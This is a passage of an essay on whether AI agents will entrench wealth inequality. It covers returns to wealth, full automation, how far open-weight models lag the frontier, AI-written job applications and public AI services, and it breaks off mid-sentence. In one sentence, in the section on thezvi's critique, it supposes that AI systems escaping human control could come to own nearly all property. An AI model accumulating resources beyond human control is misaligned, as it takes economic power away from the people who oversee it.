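In the last row, rivals keep catching up, but every three years a new system puts the same investor 3 points ahead again. A series of short leads can build nearly as much wealth as a permanent one if the same people always get the new system first.

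### When richer people earn more

If everyone earns the same return and saves the same proportion of their wealth, each person's share of total wealth stays the same. Wealth becomes more concentrated if richer people earn higher returns, for instance because they can afford more research.

Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth adds 1 percentage point to the annual return. A family with $100 million then earns 2 points more than a family with $1 million, and this lead grows as the gap between them widens. If both reinvest everything, the richer family goes from 100 times as rich as the other to 190 times after 30 years and about 1,220 times after a century. If the lead stayed at 2 points, the richer family would be 182 and 739 times as rich at those dates. The growth in the lead therefore adds little to the gap within one generation but much more over several.

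In *The Dynamics of Inequality*, Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) distinguish "scale dependence", where growth depends on how much someone already has, from "type dependence", where some people grow richer faster than others who have the same amount. They studied incomes, but say that their criticisms and remedies apply equally to models of wealth.

"The Dynamics of Inequality" (Gabaix et al., 2016) examines why top incomes in the United States have risen so quickly since the 1970s. In the standard model, everyone's income grows by a random percentage each year, with the same odds for rich and poor. This eventually produces a realistic distribution, but far too slowly to match that rise. After a change that raises inequality, the distribution as a whole takes about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape, and the very top can take about 100.

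Type dependence and scale dependence both speed this up. In Gabaix and colleagues' model with type dependence, some people have a phase of fast growth that lasts six years on average. Raising their growth advantage over everyone else from 5 to 13 percentage points a year roughly reproduces the American increase. With scale dependence, a change that favours people in proportion to how high up they already are immediately stretches the top of the distribution.

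AI could create both scale dependence and type dependence. An analyst's report creates scale dependence if it costs every investor the same but earns more for those with larger portfolios. A talent for instructing agents, which wealthier people don't necessarily have, creates type dependence. The two affect entrenchment differently. A lead of 13 points a year more than doubles a person's relative wealth in six years, so even brief leads can greatly increase dispersion if they are large enough. But if different people hold the lead each time, the richest people keep changing.

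### Evidence from Norway

Norway has unusually good data on returns because it taxes wealth, and banks and other institutions report what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used tax records from 2004 to 2015 to measure each person's return, defined as income from assets minus interest on debts, divided by the value of the assets. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned 18 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th percentile, or 10 points more after tax.

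Most of that gap comes from debt and has little to do with clever investing. People at the 10th percentile owe more than they own. Someone with $10,000 in assets that earn 3 percent and $40,000 in debts at 5 percent receives $300 and pays $2,000 in interest, a return of −17 percent on the assets. When Fagereng and colleagues looked only at financial assets such as deposits and shares, the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 1.6 percentage points.

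Returns also rose more steeply within the richest fifth, mainly because of private businesses. These earned an average of 10.4 percent a year after inflation, but the median was 0.5 percent, so a few very successful firms account for much of the average.

The study partly separates risk, scale and skill. Observable differences, such as wealth, education, debts and the riskiness of a person's assets, explain about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a fixed effect for each person, which captures whatever makes that person's returns persistently high or low, raises this to about half. The rest is mostly luck and other temporary differences.

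To isolate the effect of scale, Fagereng and colleagues followed the same people as their wealth changed. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of wealth was associated with a pre-tax return 11 percentage points higher, compared with a gap of 18 points between different people at those percentiles. Scale therefore accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap, but this includes the effects of the lower debts and riskier investments that come with being richer.

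Risk doesn't fully explain the differences in returns either. Returns on financial assets still rose with wealth after the researchers controlled for how much each person's returns fluctuated. Bank deposits provide a cleaner test because the government insured the ones in the study. Larger deposits earned higher returns, and some people persistently earned more than others on similar amounts, partly because they chose banks that paid better. More educated people tended to use those banks.

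Other research gives risk a larger role. According to Fagereng and colleagues, a study by Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini attributes the link between wealth and expected returns mostly to compensation for risk. *Top Wealth in America*, which uses American tax data, finds that the richest people earn about three times the average interest rate on bonds and similar assets, but that they also lend to much riskier borrowers.

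Richer households' higher returns may not be permanent. In the preliminary draft *Scale-Dependent Returns or Dynamics of the Interest Rate?*, Hayati (2025) examines 70 years of American data and finds that before 1980, richer households earned lower returns than poorer ones with a similar mix of assets. Hayati suggests that changes in interest rates, which affect some assets more than others of the same kind, could explain why richer households later earned higher returns.

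*Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, a newer Norwegian study covering 1993 to 2019, examines why the top 0.1 percent of households have so much more wealth than the median household between ages 45 and 64.

| Source of the extra wealth | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher saving rates | 36% |
| Inheritances | 31% |
| Higher returns | 28% |
| Higher labour income | 5% |

By these figures, better returns matter, but they account for less than a third of what sets the richest apart, so strategic AI that raised only returns would affect only that part. Returns' long-run share could be larger, because some of the inherited wealth presumably came from high returns in earlier generations.

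The Norwegian results also suggest that good agents could help people at the bottom more than people at the top. Consumer loans cost borrowers an average of 9.6 percent a year after inflation, and the rate varied widely among them. An agent could find a cheaper loan or a better savings account, as better-informed customers already do. If it cut the interest on a $10,000 debt from 20 to 10 percent, the borrower would save $1,000 a year, a gain few investors could match with $10,000. But an agent couldn't get a small saver the rate that banks reserve for large deposits.

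### What breaks up fortunes

Rich families often spend heavily, and one that spends an extra 3 percent of its fortune every year cancels out a 3-point lead. Some founders of fortunes use trusts to limit how quickly their descendants can spend the money. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect such arrangements to spread, and suggest that an AI agent may be easier to bind to a policy than a person is. An heir can pressure a human trustee or wait for a more generous one, but an AI trustee might follow the founder's rules for centuries. Strategic AI could therefore weaken one of the main limits on family fortunes.

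Division among heirs reduces a family's lead more slowly. A lead of 3 percentage points a year for 30 years multiplies a family's relative wealth by 2.46. If two children divide that wealth equally, each has 1.23 times as much as the sole heir of a family that started with the same wealth but had no such lead. With three children, each has 0.82 times as much. Marrying someone equally rich makes up for a division between two heirs, but not among three.

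Skill at investing passes only weakly from parents to children. In Fagereng and colleagues' data, when a father's return ranked 10 percentiles higher, his child's ranked only about 1.6 percentiles higher, and the children of fathers with exceptional returns mostly had returns closer to the average. By contrast, a family can pass on an AI system with its records and instructions intact. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about new entrepreneurs, who disrupt old fortunes today but could not if they were machines that rich families owned and bequeathed. Heirs can already hire good managers, so AI would extend an existing advantage.

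Volatility makes a fortune typically grow more slowly than its average return. A fortune that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent ends up a quarter smaller, even though its average return is zero. The typical growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance. If AI raises an investor's average return by 3 points but doubles volatility from 15 to 30 percent, the typical growth rate falls by about 0.4 points. AI that spreads risk better could therefore do more to preserve a fortune than AI that finds more profitable bets.

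In theory, someone who wants the largest long-run fortune can best balance growth and risk by following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves equally and can choose from the same investments, people who approximately follow this rule end up owning nearly everything. Any competent AI agent could apply the rule, but its user would still have to accept its advice after a bad year.

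Taxes narrowed the gap in Norwegian returns from 18 percentage points to 10, partly because borrowers could deduct interest. Tax planning could reverse some of that. Suppose a rich family pays 1 percent of its wealth in tax each year and finds a legal way to halve the bill. It gains half a percentage point a year, which multiplies its relative wealth by 1.16 over 30 years. Tax planning is one of the likelier ways for a small strategic advantage to last because a tax strategy, unlike a trading strategy, keeps working after many people copy it, until the government changes the law or challenges the strategy.

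Cheap AI advice would extend this kind of tax planning to people who are comfortable but not rich. It would do little for people whose only income is wages, because they usually have little they can rearrange to reduce their taxes. Tax authorities can also use AI to detect avoidance, so the outcome depends on whether they or the tax planners improve faster.

The effect of a tax on inequality and mobility also depends on the kind of tax. *Wealth taxation, capital gains taxation and the inequality-mobility trade-off* (van Langenhove, Lorenz and Schulz-Gebhard, 2026) models a capital gains tax that takes most from the people with the largest gains. In the model, this tax reduces inequality but also makes it harder for people to overtake each other in wealth. A wealth tax in the same model lowers the average growth of everyone's wealth without reducing the variance of that growth.

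New fortunes push old ones down the ranking even when the old ones keep growing. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* reports that about a quarter of the wealthiest households started with negative wealth on average, then earned high incomes, saved heavily and got high returns. Fagereng and colleagues found that 21 percent of business owners in the poorest tenth reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7 percent of other people who started there. Many of those owners had borrowed heavily to build their firms, so they weren't poor in the usual sense.

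Barr suggests that AI could help people who have a good idea but lack skills such as accounting to start a business. That would help more newcomers become wealthy. But established firms can use AI to spot promising rivals early and buy them or undercut them, so AI could make new fortunes either more or less common.

*Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) shows that if people never changed places in the wealth distribution, it could stabilize only if everyone came to save the same proportion of their wealth. Otherwise, those who saved more would keep getting further ahead.

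### Full automation with equal AI

AI could also entrench wealth even if no one has a better agent than anyone else. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, think he was wrong about the past. When owners accumulate more machines but the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less, so the return on capital falls and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 percent.

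Full automation would remove that correction. If machines can do all the work, including building and running other machines, extra machines stay useful no matter how few workers there are. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100 percent, and people's incomes depend almost entirely on what they own.

The law of motion shows why losing wages would matter so much. Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $100,000, and both earn 5 percent a year and reinvest all of it. If the second family also saves $20,000 a year from wages, after 30 years it has about $1.8 million and the first has about $45 million. The first family is then 24 times as rich as the second, down from 100 times at the start. Without the savings from wages, the ratio would have stayed at 100.

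The wealth gap between the two families can widen even if they have the same AI adviser and neither has beaten the other in a negotiation or a trade. If both now live off their capital, and the richer family spends 1 percent of its wealth a year while the poorer one spends 3 percent, the richer family goes from being 100 times as wealthy as the poorer one to 182 times as wealthy in 30 years. Trammell and Patel therefore expect persistent savers to pull ahead even when the best AI makes everyone's investment decisions.

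Unequal access would widen the gap further, but the unequal access might be to investments rather than to AI. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and small investors usually can't buy shares in such firms. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* finds that valuable innovation has also shifted towards private firms, whose owners are mostly wealthy. An excellent AI adviser is of limited use to savers who can't buy the best investments.

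The same argument applies between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining their workers with imported machines and know-how. If workers no longer mattered, countries' relative incomes would roughly follow how much capital they already had.

### Who owns the shares

How unequal such a world would be at first depends on who owns capital now. Trammell and Patel give figures for American households' holdings of public stocks in 2023. The table compares these with the first section's figures for shares of total wealth in the second quarter of 2026.

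| Households by wealth | Share of public stocks, 2023 | Share of all wealth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 28.8% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2.3% |

The stock figures probably come from the same Federal Reserve accounts as the wealth figures, so they don't show who owns AI companies in particular.

If AI made all public companies more valuable, the average household in the top 1 percent would gain about 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. About 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would become much more useful in an automated economy.

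Stock ownership is similarly concentrated when people are ranked by income. Lichtenberg reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the top fifth of earners hold 87 percent of the stocks and mutual funds that people own directly. The top fifth's holdings are worth six times their annual earnings from work, while those of the bottom two fifths are worth about one year's earnings. A top-earning household would need only a 4 percent rise in its portfolio to offset a 1 percent loss of earnings to AI.

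Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is currently 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by their estimate, well over 0.9 for stocks. If income came only from capital, and everyone then had the same saving rate, rate of return and tax rate, the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

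### Objections to the automation argument

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100 percent. He argues that a 100 percent share requires one of two extreme conditions. Either people have no advantage over machines in any task, or capital grows without limit while wages become negligible by comparison.

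For capital to grow without limit, the return on one more machine must always cover its loss of value plus whatever savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because existing machines soon become obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, every additional machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many there already are. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 percent.

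This objection is strong against the most extreme forecast but weaker against the worry about inequality. If capital's share of income rose from 35 to 70 percent, the people who own most of the stock would still gain enormously. But workers would keep earning some wages they could save, so poorer families would have a way to catch up.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. Albrecht replies that savers who insist on a fixed after-tax return would save less. Firms would then have less equipment, and wages would fall for as long as people still worked for a living.

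In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but finds those assumptions implausible. They assume that people stay in control of far more capable AI systems and that the law protects property claims of any size. If AI systems could own property, they might end up with nearly all of it for the same reason that thrifty families grow richer than others, since an AI system needn't spend anything on living comfortably.

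thezvi also disputes that the inequality would be bad in itself. In a world that rich, a very small tax could give everyone far more than they have today, and thezvi would happily accept that even if other people owned galaxies. This puts absolute living standards ahead of relative welfare. But thezvi agrees that great wealth can buy political power, which could allow the owners to block even a small tax.

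### The Foundation's dissent

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, rejects the forecast of soaring inequality altogether. Its publication *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (Atkinson, 2026) answers three arguments for that forecast.

One argument is that a few AI companies will capture most of the economy's profits. Atkinson replies that AI companies have to compete for customers, and that hotels, carmakers and insurers will use AI as a tool while continuing to run their own businesses. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on AI companies capturing most of the profits. If hotels and carmakers replaced their workers with machines, the income would go to their owners, and the same households own most of those shares.

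Atkinson also rejects the claim that AI will do every job, however capable robots become, and lists nurses, plumbers, chefs and kindergarten teachers among the jobs that will remain. Atkinson argues that where automation eliminates jobs, it lowers prices, and people spend the savings on things that create other jobs. This contradicts the central premise of *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Trammell and Patel answer that automation doesn't have to replace every nurse or chef, as long as customers regard the machine's service as a reasonably close substitute, and Atkinson offers no evidence that customers won't.

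Atkinson thinks AI could hurt highly paid professionals rather than favour them. If it eliminated half of lawyers' and consultants' jobs, there would be fewer high earners, and everyone else would pay less for legal and consulting services. This is plausible for wages, but Atkinson writes about income and doesn't discuss who owns wealth.

Atkinson also doesn't discuss what happens when some people have better agents than others. Atkinson comes closest in remarking that inequality comes mainly from people like sports stars and hedge fund managers, and that AI won't change this unless it can automate the stock traders. So far, generative AI seems to have raised returns at large hedge funds instead. Atkinson's point about competition is relevant to access, because competition that holds down AI companies' profits also makes good agents cheaper for everyone else.

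## How fast strategic capability spreads

Competition makes good AI agents cheaper, but people who use them may still be at a disadvantage to those with better ones. The last claim in the entrenchment argument is that this advantage lasts, which depends on how far behind other people are and what they use AI for.

### A moving frontier

Suppose the best AI system gains 5 points a month on some test, and everyone else uses systems that are three months behind. Both improve at the same speed, so the gap stays at 15 points for as long as they keep improving.

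In some tasks, an agent only has to be good enough. Suppose it takes a score of 100 to spot an unfair clause in a lease. The best system reaches that score first, and the others follow three months later. After that, a tenant with an older system spots the clause as well as anyone. In a contest, though, winning depends on being better than the rival. If a lead of 15 points makes each dollar count twice as much, the better-equipped company in the licence example wins 67 percent of the time, however good both systems become.

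| Months from now | Best system | Other systems | Others spot the clause? | User of the best system wins the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 | No | 67% |
| 8 | 100 | 85 | No | 67% |
| 11 | 115 | 100 | Yes | 67% |
| 60 | 360 | 345 | Yes | 67% |

The last column assumes that a 15-point lead gives the same advantage at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If a system's strength were proportional to its score, the leader would win 57 percent of the time at first but only 51 percent after five years. The gap in points can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If progress sped up to 10 points a month, systems three months behind would trail by 30 points.

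The effect of an AI advantage on wealth depends on how long the advantage lasts. An investor whose AI adds 3 points to annual returns gains only about 0.75 percent in total if everyone else has an equal system three months later and nothing better follows. An investor who always stays three months ahead could keep the 3-point lead and, after 30 years, have more than twice the wealth of a rival who started with the same amount.

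A threshold can also rise. If a landlord's AI agent learns to write unfair clauses that older systems miss, the score needed to spot them goes up as the best systems improve. Reading a lease then becomes a contest too, because the outcome depends on how the tenant's system compares with the landlord's.

"AI is getting cheaper for everyone" can mean that a given level of performance costs less every year, which is enough for tasks that require only a fixed level of performance. It can also mean that it costs less to have AI as good as one's rivals have, which is what matters in a contest.

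### The price of a fixed level of performance

Sharp and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index on the falling cost of running models. The index tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge, which fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024.

The price of the best model has fallen far less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its release in March 2023, and Anthropic charges $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Current models also tend to write many more tokens before they answer, so a task done with the best model can cost more than it used to.

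According to the newsletter Interconnects, the best closed models, which only their developers can run or rent out, keep making more valuable tasks possible, but the cost of a task drops enormously once a freely licensed open-weight model can do it. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost.

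The discount on open-weight models is smaller for those close to the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the scores come from an outside testing company.

### How far behind open-weight models are

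Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model or sell access to it, so the date when an open-weight model matches a proprietary one is a rough guide to when a capability stops being exclusive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

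This lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Comparisons made on release day therefore understate how far behind users of open-weight models usually are. Raschka finds that even release-day lags have not shrunk steadily since 2024: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

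Epoch AI uses a different index and estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. That equals 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 its estimate was about three months. Both kinds of model improved greatly between the two estimates, so this looks much like the moving frontier in the example.

The lag is longer in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compare models on cybersecurity tests for Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested slightly older models, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10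 months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on one set of 70 tasks.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models' lag is about twice as long on benchmarks with secret questions as on those with public ones.

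| What the tests measure | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
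| Various abilities, secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

None of these tests measures bargaining or litigation. The closest evidence comes from TERMS-Bench, the price negotiation test described earlier, in which the open-weight Gemma-4-31B captured as much of the surplus as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released Gemma six weeks after Gemini, so the lag on that test was at most six weeks. But newer and stronger models didn't reliably bargain better on it, so it's hard to say how far ahead the frontier was.

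Mozilla's analysis shows a threshold and a lasting gap in the same data. It uses results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag lets them handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

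times as long. On tasks of less than eight hours, Mozilla finds, either kind of model does the job. If strength in the licence contest were proportional to this length, however, the user of the closed model would win 64 percent of the time and net 40, and the other side would net 13.

Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures for general ability give little reason to expect that.

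A cheap subscription includes one of the best public models, so the lag of open-weight models matters mainly to people who rely on free services or live where the leading companies don't sell. Frontier capabilities take longer still to reach models that people can run at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

### Models that companies have not released

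All these comparisons start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the figures are minimum estimates of the lag behind the best existing system.

Companies occasionally reveal how long they held a model back. Epoch AI lists December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as its release date, almost four months later. Someone using an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier would have been about seven months behind OpenAI's staff. OpenAI may have spent some of that time finishing the model, so its staff didn't necessarily have the final version throughout. A milder case is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which selected organisations could use at least twelve days before ordinary firms.

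Two cases chosen by the companies themselves can't establish the average delay before a model's release. Competition should shorten the delay, since a model earns nothing from customers until they can use it, but safety testing may lengthen it. In principle, a company could also use a private model to trade shares or negotiate with suppliers. How much companies do this is not public.

### Wheeler's "token divide"

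Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close a growing gap in access to "intelligence itself".

Corporate spending gives this view some support. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee per month. That limit is about 88 times the price of Claude's $17 plan. Fortune connects such spending to the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises.

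Tullock's contest model shows why cheaper tokens might not help the poorer side. If the price falls to a tenth and both sides buy ten times as many tokens, their odds of winning stay the same. Frazier imagines a restaurant owner in Texas whose landlord, insurer and largest competitor all use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot with a usage limit. A better free chatbot would help her understand an eviction notice, but it would help her less against the competitor, who would also have a better system.

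Asia Times (2026) similarly complains that most users' allowances are shrinking while a well-funded minority uses as many tokens as it can. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes a divide between heavy users of the best systems, who build software and start companies with them, and most people, who use AI as a better search bar and to get through email faster.

In the opposing case, extra tokens eventually add little. In the earlier example, sellers quoted prices between 60 and 100. Suppose a small buyer can afford 5 quotes and a buyer with 88 times the money can afford 440. The small buyer expects to pay 66.67 and the richer one 60.09. If collecting a quote then costs a tenth as much and each buyer collects ten times as many, they expect to pay 60.78 and 60.01. The richer buyer still has 88 times as many quotes, but the difference in price has shrunk from more than 6 to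 less than 1.

Rich users also don't seem to be pricing others out so far. Fortune (2026) found in September that impressive new models weren't causing sustained rises in the price of AI computing. That could change. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, argues that forecasting this market is like forecasting broadband in 1998. A token's price will fall between what it costs to produce and what it earns the buyer, but nobody knows what either figure will be in the years ahead.

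Wheeler's warning therefore seems most relevant to lawsuits, auctions and other contests where more computing power keeps improving the odds of winning. It applies least to shopping and routine paperwork, where a modest budget buys nearly all the benefit.

### What spreads more slowly than models

The early AI hedge funds took about eight years to lose their lead, much longer than any lag in the table. Copying a model takes hours, but the other things that make it useful can take years to build up.

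A business collects private data only as fast as it operates. Suppose an established landlord has records of 5,000 lettings and a newcomer adds 500 a year. The newcomer needs ten years to collect as many, but much of the disadvantage disappears sooner. If rents for similar flats typically vary by $200, the newcomer can estimate the average to within about $9 after one year, compared with $3 for the established landlord. The established landlord keeps an advantage in unusual cases. For a situation that arises once in a thousand lettings, it has about five examples, while the newcomer probably has none after a year.

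Private data may also slow the spread of the models themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers of open-weight models mostly don't receive. It predicts that open-weight models will spread mainly in repetitive work.

An agent needs permission to connect to other systems. A tenant can download a model, but the bank decides whether an agent may make payments, and the landlord decides whether it may book a viewing. Sharp and colleagues warn that citizens without an agent could find it harder to get what they are entitled to if public offices begin to design their services around agents. They expect most people to have basic agents, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

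Skill spreads unevenly too. According to Brookings, less educated people, older people and women make up large shares of those who don't use AI. Microsoft researchers found more use of ChatGPT in coastal cities than in the South, Appalachia and the Midwest. But Sharp and colleagues point out that ChatGPT use has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond that of earlier, more technical AI tools, because people can use it in ordinary language.

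Trust may take the longest to develop. Most Americans neither trust AI nor fully understand it, according to Axios, and people who won't let an agent negotiate for them gain nothing when it gets better. A business must also earn its customers' trust. On its first day, a new seller can run the same agent as an established one, but good reviews take years to build up.

### What happened when everyone could write a good application

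Job applications show what can happen when a strategic capability reaches nearly everyone. Before AI, a tailored cover letter was useful to employers partly because it took effort. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how a signal can reveal ability when it is harder for less able people to send. Suppose an interview is worth $20 to an applicant. A capable programmer quickly sees what a job requires and can write a tailored letter with $10 worth of time, while a weaker one needs $30. Only the capable programmer writes one, so the employer can tell who is capable. If AI writes the letter for almost nothing, both applicants send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

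Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They studied coding jobs and used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. The site's records also showed how long applicants spent on their proposals.

Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, a large advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers paid much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

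Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market using data from before language models arrived, and simulated how hiring would work if proposals revealed nothing about ability.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total surplus | −4% |
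| Employers' total surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Able workers lose because they can't easily compete on price alone. They tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives. Employers get less capable workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Saving effort raises total welfare in the licence contest, but here total surplus falls even though nobody spends time on proposals any more, because that effort had helped employers choose.

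The simulation removes the signal and holds everything else constant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened on the same website when a real AI writing tool was introduced. On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that wrote tailored letters for workers. Workers needed a membership costing at least $8.95 a month to use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The study compares workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

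Access to the tool made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Workers wrote only about a sixth of all letters with it, so the effect of using it was much larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. People who had previously written the least tailored letters improved most. Access also appeared to raise the chance of hearing from an employer by about 5 percent, but that result did not hold in some of the researchers' checks.

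Employers adapted within a month. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply fell by 52 percent, and by more among employers who had recently hired for similar work. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote good letters themselves lost much of the benefit.

Employers relied more on workers' records instead. The correlation between replies and the website's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22 percent. This helps established workers and hurts newcomers, who can't get a good record without first getting work. AI therefore made writing skill less of an advantage but strengthened the more lasting advantage of a good reputation. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for a good letter, since in Galdin and Silbert's estimates, it and the other visible facts about workers explained only about 3 percent of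 the variation in ability.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, while the simulation showed a 5 percent fall in wages. The two results may be compatible, because the simulation removes the signal entirely, whereas in the real market most letters still came from people who hadn't used the tool. The data also end five months after the tool's launch, and Cui and colleagues call their result preliminary.

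Workers could still gain by editing the tool's letters. Most submitted them with little or no change, but those who already wrote well spent longer editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Part of that difference may be because people take more care over jobs that suit them.

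## Policies that would change who gains

Each claim in the entrenchment argument suggests a different kind of policy. Governments could give more people good agents, change the rules under which agents compete, limit how far gains compound, or help everyone else catch up sooner. Some people doubt that unequal agents need any special rule.

### The comparison with lawyers

Societies already let rich people hire better lawyers and financial advisers than poor people can afford, and Sharp and colleagues ask whether unequal access to AI agents should be held to a stricter standard. The case against restricting agents is that fraud is illegal whether a person or an agent commits it, and that a $17 subscription already narrows the gap created by legal fees. Restrictions could also protect the advantage of people who can still pay for human experts.

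But agents scale in a way people do not. A good lawyer can take only so many cases, so even a rich landlord would never assign one to every lease. In the earlier procurement example, the retailer gains $2 million a year, but no supplier would go to court over its $400 loss. Sharp and colleagues note that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up gradually without any single clear wrong.

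AI agents can work at scale for tenants as well as landlords, which is a better argument for spreading agents than for restricting them. Societies already try to limit the effects of unequal legal representation. Many countries fund legal aid, and California generally bars lawyers from representing people in small claims court. Proposals for AI similarly either help the weaker side or limit how much the stronger side's advantage matters.

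### A guaranteed minimum

If money buys better agents, the most direct response is to guarantee everyone a decent one. Sharp and colleagues discuss this idea as "universal basic agency". The argument is that access to an agent is what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something useful whatever a person wants from life, so justice requires that every citizen have it. Everyone would need an agent good enough to make a real difference, although richer people could still have better ones or more of them.

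A government could run such a service itself or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues leave that choice open but warn that governments have a mixed record with digital services. A single official provider could also lock in its users and weaken competition.

South Korea's free public AI service is due to start on December 15, according to *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will offer it without usage limits (Han, 2026, *Can AI be a public utility?*). The state is providing up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year and plans to cover operating costs from 2027. People will also be able to ask the service for reservations and payments by messenger, phone call or text (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*).

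Computing power may limit what "unlimited" means. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, starts from Nvidia's figure of about 10,000 tokens a second for one B200 running a medium-sized model. If each user asks four questions a day, each answer takes 500 tokens and peak demand is six times the average, 256 chips can serve

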